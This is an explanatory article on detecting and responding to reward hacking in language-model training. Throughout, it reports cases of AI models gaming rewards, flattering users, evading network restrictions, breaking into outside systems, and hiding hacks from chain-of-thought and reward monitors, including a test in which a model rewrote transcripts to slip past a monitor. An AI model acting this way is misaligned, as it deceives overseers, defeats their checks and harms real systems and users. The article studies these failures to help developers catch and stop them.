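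### Mistakes the software shares with the scorer

The planted bonus made detection easier in one respect, because the researchers told the judge, but not RHDA, to reward self-praise. In an ordinary run, the scorer may favour confident claims because language models often do, and a detector built on a similar model may not flag them. The Arena-Hard judge's preference for the self-praising VerInstruct model may be an example.

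In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with reward models. They trained one model to find exploits in a reward model and a classifier to recognise those exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During later training, the classifier reduced the reward for suspicious answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the policy gamed 18.4% of coding tasks, compared with 36.4% under a method that looks for disagreement between reward models. Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap to biases that the reward models share because they learned from the same data. That is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways, and the experiment measured how well they reduced gaming, not how well they detected it.

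Using a detector from a different developer may reduce the overlap but can't guarantee independence, since many models are trained on similar text. Evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment is safer.

### What a person still has to read

Software is good at searching every stored checkpoint, counting a named pattern and finding when it started to become more common. A person still has to decide whether the pattern makes the answers worse. RHDA could show that advice to see a doctor had spread among high-scoring answers, but someone with medical knowledge would have to judge whether patients needed it.

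People also need to read outputs that the software hasn't flagged, because otherwise they will never see a shortcut that the software can't recognise. The short readings of 20 top-scoring outputs described earlier can serve this purpose. Reviewers should do them before seeing the software's report, which could narrow their attention as a checklist can.

The engineer can test the software with anchor items, which are examples with known answers, as exam boards test markers. For example, in a copy of the log, the engineer could add self-praise to 5% of the top outputs from the middle checkpoints and 20% of those from the final ones, leaving the early ones unchanged. The real scorer should then rescore the edited outputs. If the software misses the increase, its finding no problem in the original log is weak evidence that the run is free of reward hacking.

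## What should follow a warning, and what has happened in real training runs?

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, after seeing signs of reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes those signs and what the company did next.

### Anthropic's rollback

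Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, and the model carried the habit over to tasks that didn't. It also piled disclaimers and caveats onto its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned this behaviour, changed the training environments (the tasks and the code that scores them) and resumed training.

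Someone reading high-scoring outputs could have spotted both habits, but the post doesn't say whether anyone did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a broader review, in which Claude Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts sampled from across much of training and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points in the run. If this review caught the two habits, the episode supports reading outputs throughout training, but it provides little evidence about whether to start with the highest-scoring ones.

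A large sample is more likely to catch rare behavior. The review found that the model occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut. It attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes, so someone reading 300 random episodes would have had a 14% chance of seeing an attempt.

Anthropic didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training, when going back to a clean checkpoint would usually mean discarding much more work than it would have earlier. The company then expanded its monitoring from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment, before and during training. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the system could vet them, and a person had to judge each one it flagged.

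In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs. That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations, so the share that a model could exploit was presumably smaller. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

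The monitors also miss some reward hacks. Anthropic reported in its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview that its training monitor detected about 90% of the reward hacks used to test it. One hack it didn't reliably detect was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grading model accepted it. This resembles the physics answer described earlier, which earned a perfect score by claiming to meet the rubric.

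Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable, to see how the flaws would affect it. In simulations, the model tampered with its own reward function and attacked outside systems. Before this training, the model did nothing as severe.

### A vague doubt and good numbers

Anthropic could point to specific habits, but OpenAI had much less to go on in April 2025, when it was deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, and OpenAI had no release test for it.

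OpenAI released the update, which validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company later said the release was "the wrong call" and committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the numbers look good.

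The good user-trial results were weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic, because people often like flattery and a sycophantic model could do well in such a trial. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, so the trial partly measured what training had optimised and was closer to another proxy reward than to a gold metric.

An example with invented figures shows how much difference this makes. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious behavioural flaw, and the results of different checks are independent once we know whether an update is flawed.

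| Evidence | Chance if flawed | Chance if sound | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 10% |
| Testers feel something is off | 60% | 15% | 31% |
| Testers' doubts and a good user trial | 80% for the trial | 90% for the trial | 28% |
| Testers' doubts and a good sycophancy test | 20% for the test | 90% for the test | 9% |

Passing the user trial barely changes the probability that the update is flawed, because flawed updates usually pass too. Passing a test aimed at the suspected flaw brings the probability back to roughly where it started. At 28%, a delay is worthwhile if a bad release would do more than about three and a half times as much harm as the delay.

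How often testers doubt sound updates matters just as much. If they doubted half of all sound updates instead of 15%, their doubts would raise the probability of a flaw only from 10% to 12%. OpenAI's account covers one case that went wrong and doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. A team can estimate this rate for its own reviewers by recording every doubt and what came of it.

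Checking during training takes a few hours of reading, so even a vague doubt is usually enough reason to do it, but discarding days of training requires stronger evidence.

### The response in six steps

1. **Confirm the pattern on fresh samples.** Draw new outputs from the same checkpoint and count again.
2. **Run the gold metric early.** Compare the current checkpoint with one from before the pattern appeared.
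3. **Pause.** Stop the run, or remove only the affected environment from training.
4. **Go back.** Restore a checkpoint from before onset.
5. **Repair the scorer or environment.** Fix whatever rewarded the shortcut.
6. **Resume.** Review more often until the run has passed the point where the shortcut first spread.

A warning makes the gold metric more affordable because the engineer knows which checkpoints to compare. At the prices quoted earlier, 500 human comparisons between two checkpoints would cost $1,000 to $2,500 and show how often people prefer one checkpoint's answers, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. If quality has dropped, the warning is urgent. If quality is steady, the model may still be hacking the reward, so the engineer still needs to rescore some answers with the suspected feature removed, as described earlier.

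Training can often continue during these checks. If the warning is real, the engineer will discard the extra steps, but pausing would have left the machines idle for the same hours. If the warning is false, the run has lost no time. Pausing at this stage saves money only if the machines can do other work or the company can stop paying for them.

The case for pausing training is stronger if the model can reach real systems. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, after its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after Claude models took unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests. These pauses followed security incidents rather than a change in high-scoring outputs, but they show that developers can stop part of their training and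 continue with the rest.

Anthropic's risk update recommends finding the root cause, such as an incorrect reward signal. To avoid fixing only the test, it describes a process in which engineers don't use the monitoring that found the problem to repair it. They build a small separate evaluation that recreates the problem, use it to compare possible fixes, and take any new training data from a third source. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training directly on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

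Checkpoint reviewers can follow the same plan. To stop the judge from rewarding self-praise, the engineer would write new prompts, collect answers with and without self-praise, and adjust the judge until both versions get the same score. The engineer would not use the fixed prompt set for this, so that the next review remains an independent check.

Resuming training should depend on evidence that the repair works. In April, Anthropic required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. OpenAI was more cautious about its largest planned run and first wanted to train at a smaller scale, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

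### Which checkpoint is safe?

An engineer can use the estimated onset to decide where to look for a clean checkpoint, but the checkpoint at onset is too late because the shortcut has already spread by then.

Suppose the engineer in the earlier example, where a closing phrase spreads among the top-scored outputs, confirms the problem at step 450. In the last column below, we assume that the run would repeat itself if nobody repaired the scorer.

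| Return to step | Steps discarded | Top outputs with the phrase | Steps until 30% have it, without a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 | 70 | 30% | 0 |
| 360 | 90 | 17% | 20 |
| 340 | 110 | 6% | 40 |
| 300 | 150 | 5% | 80 |
| 150 | 300 | 3% | 230 |

Step 340 is a good checkpoint to return to. Going back to step 150 would discard another 190 steps to reduce the phrase's frequency by three percentage points. Going back only to step 380 would save 40 steps but keep a policy that already uses the phrase in almost a third of its best-scoring answers.

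If the estimate is too early, the engineer repeats a known amount of training. The effect of a late estimate is harder to predict, because repairing the scorer may not remove the habit. If the repaired scorer neither rewards nor penalizes the phrase, and the phrase is unrelated to quality, it will tend to stay as common as it was. The engineer may then have to go back a second time.

It is therefore safer to restore a checkpoint from just before the earliest plausible onset. In the planted-bonus format run, the earliest estimate was just after step 300 and the latest was near step 440, so restoring step 300 instead of step 440 would mean repeating 140 more steps of training. That may be less work than repeating the whole response to the warning. Before training resumes, someone should compare the chosen checkpoint's top outputs with the starting policy's. The checkpoint must include the optimiser's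 internal state as well as the model's weights, or training won't continue as it did before.

Some problems don't start at a clear point in training. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. One cause was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. The researchers found examples in training transcripts, but the rate of biased reasoning didn't rise during training, and they couldn't identify a single root cause. Comparing checkpoints would have shown no change, and there would have been no obvious checkpoint to return to.

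### Why the warning sign should not become a penalty

If software subtracted points whenever it detected the warning sign, but nobody repaired the scorer, the scorer would still reward the underlying behaviour. The versions of that behaviour that the software missed would then score highest.

Suppose that self-praise earns a bonus of 0.5 and appears in 1% of outputs. A filter catches nine in ten of these and subtracts 1 point from each. Self-praise that the filter catches now loses 0.5 overall, while self-praise that it misses still gains 0.5. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, the exponential rule from earlier gives these results:

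| | Before training | After training with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise that the filter catches | 0.9% | 0.005% |
| Self-praise that the filter misses | 0.1% | 13% |

The filter now detects almost no self-praise, but self-praise is 13 times as common as before. The penalty did help in one sense, since self-praise would have reached 60% without it, but it helps less as optimisation gets stronger. With β at 0.05, self-praise that the filter misses reaches 96%. Removing the bonus would have left self-praise at 1% in both cases.

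In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported a similar pattern in *CoT Monitoring*. They had a second model read the written reasoning of coding agents, known as the chain of thought, and used its verdict in the training reward. The agents became more capable and better aligned with a little optimisation, but with too much they kept hacking without revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which pressure on the model's written reasoning made it mention hacking less often while signs of hacking in its solutions increased.

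Anthropic doesn't train directly against its reward-hacking monitors, and a test in its risk update supports that choice. Researchers asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of known hacks so that the monitor would be less likely to detect them. No hack fell below the threshold for a severe issue after a single attempt, but about 40% did when the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning. Training against a monitor could apply similar pressure over many more attempts.

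Such pressure can also arise by accident. A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and Anthropic is unsure how much this affected the model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such errors can hide how models game their training, or make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional.

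Developers can still penalise bad behaviour itself. After early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added environments that penalised actions such as gaining unauthorised access. These environments gave no reward for completing the task, so hiding the behaviour would have earned nothing extra. In the self-praise example, the equivalent would be removing the bonus as well as adding the penalty.

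### Who can stop a run?

If a team waits for a warning before deciding what would justify stopping, it will have to decide while the reward is rising and a deadline is approaching. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in summer 2026 even though they were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings (Fortune, 2026), but smaller warnings with no public incident behind them are easier to dismiss.

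Rules written before training can specify both the response and who makes the decision. These are illustrative:

| Event | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer sees a suspicious pattern | Check fresh samples within a day while training continues | Any reviewer |
| The pattern recurs and raises the score without improving quality | Stop the run or remove the affected environment | Engineer on duty |
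| The gold metric falls by more than its margin of error | Stop the run | Engineer on duty |
| The model reaches systems that it shouldn't | Stop immediately | Anyone, or monitoring software |
| The team wants to dismiss a warning | Record the evidence and get a second opinion | Someone who didn't build the environment |
| The team wants to resume | Test the repair on stored outputs | Someone outside the training team |

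These rules make stopping training easier than restarting it, because a mistaken stop causes some idle time, while restarting with the same flaw can force another rollback. Anthropic found that its reviewers had rejected valid flags, and the rule on dismissals addresses that problem.

Anthropic's August post doesn't say who ordered the February rollback or whether it followed a rule set in advance. The company did set up a formal review for the next stage, when employees would start using Mythos Preview as an agent on internal systems. A small group spent 24 hours running about a dozen kinds of test, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed that single recommendation before allowing wider use.

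The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, in internal use. Anthropic concluded that the short window had encouraged testers to look for blatant failures, and that the tests hadn't included enough long agent sessions. Monitoring during training had already found loosely similar reward hacking, but it wasn't clear how this behaviour would carry over to real use. A rule for such cases could specify which extra test each warning sign requires, such as a set of long agent sessions, and keep the model restricted until someone has read the results.
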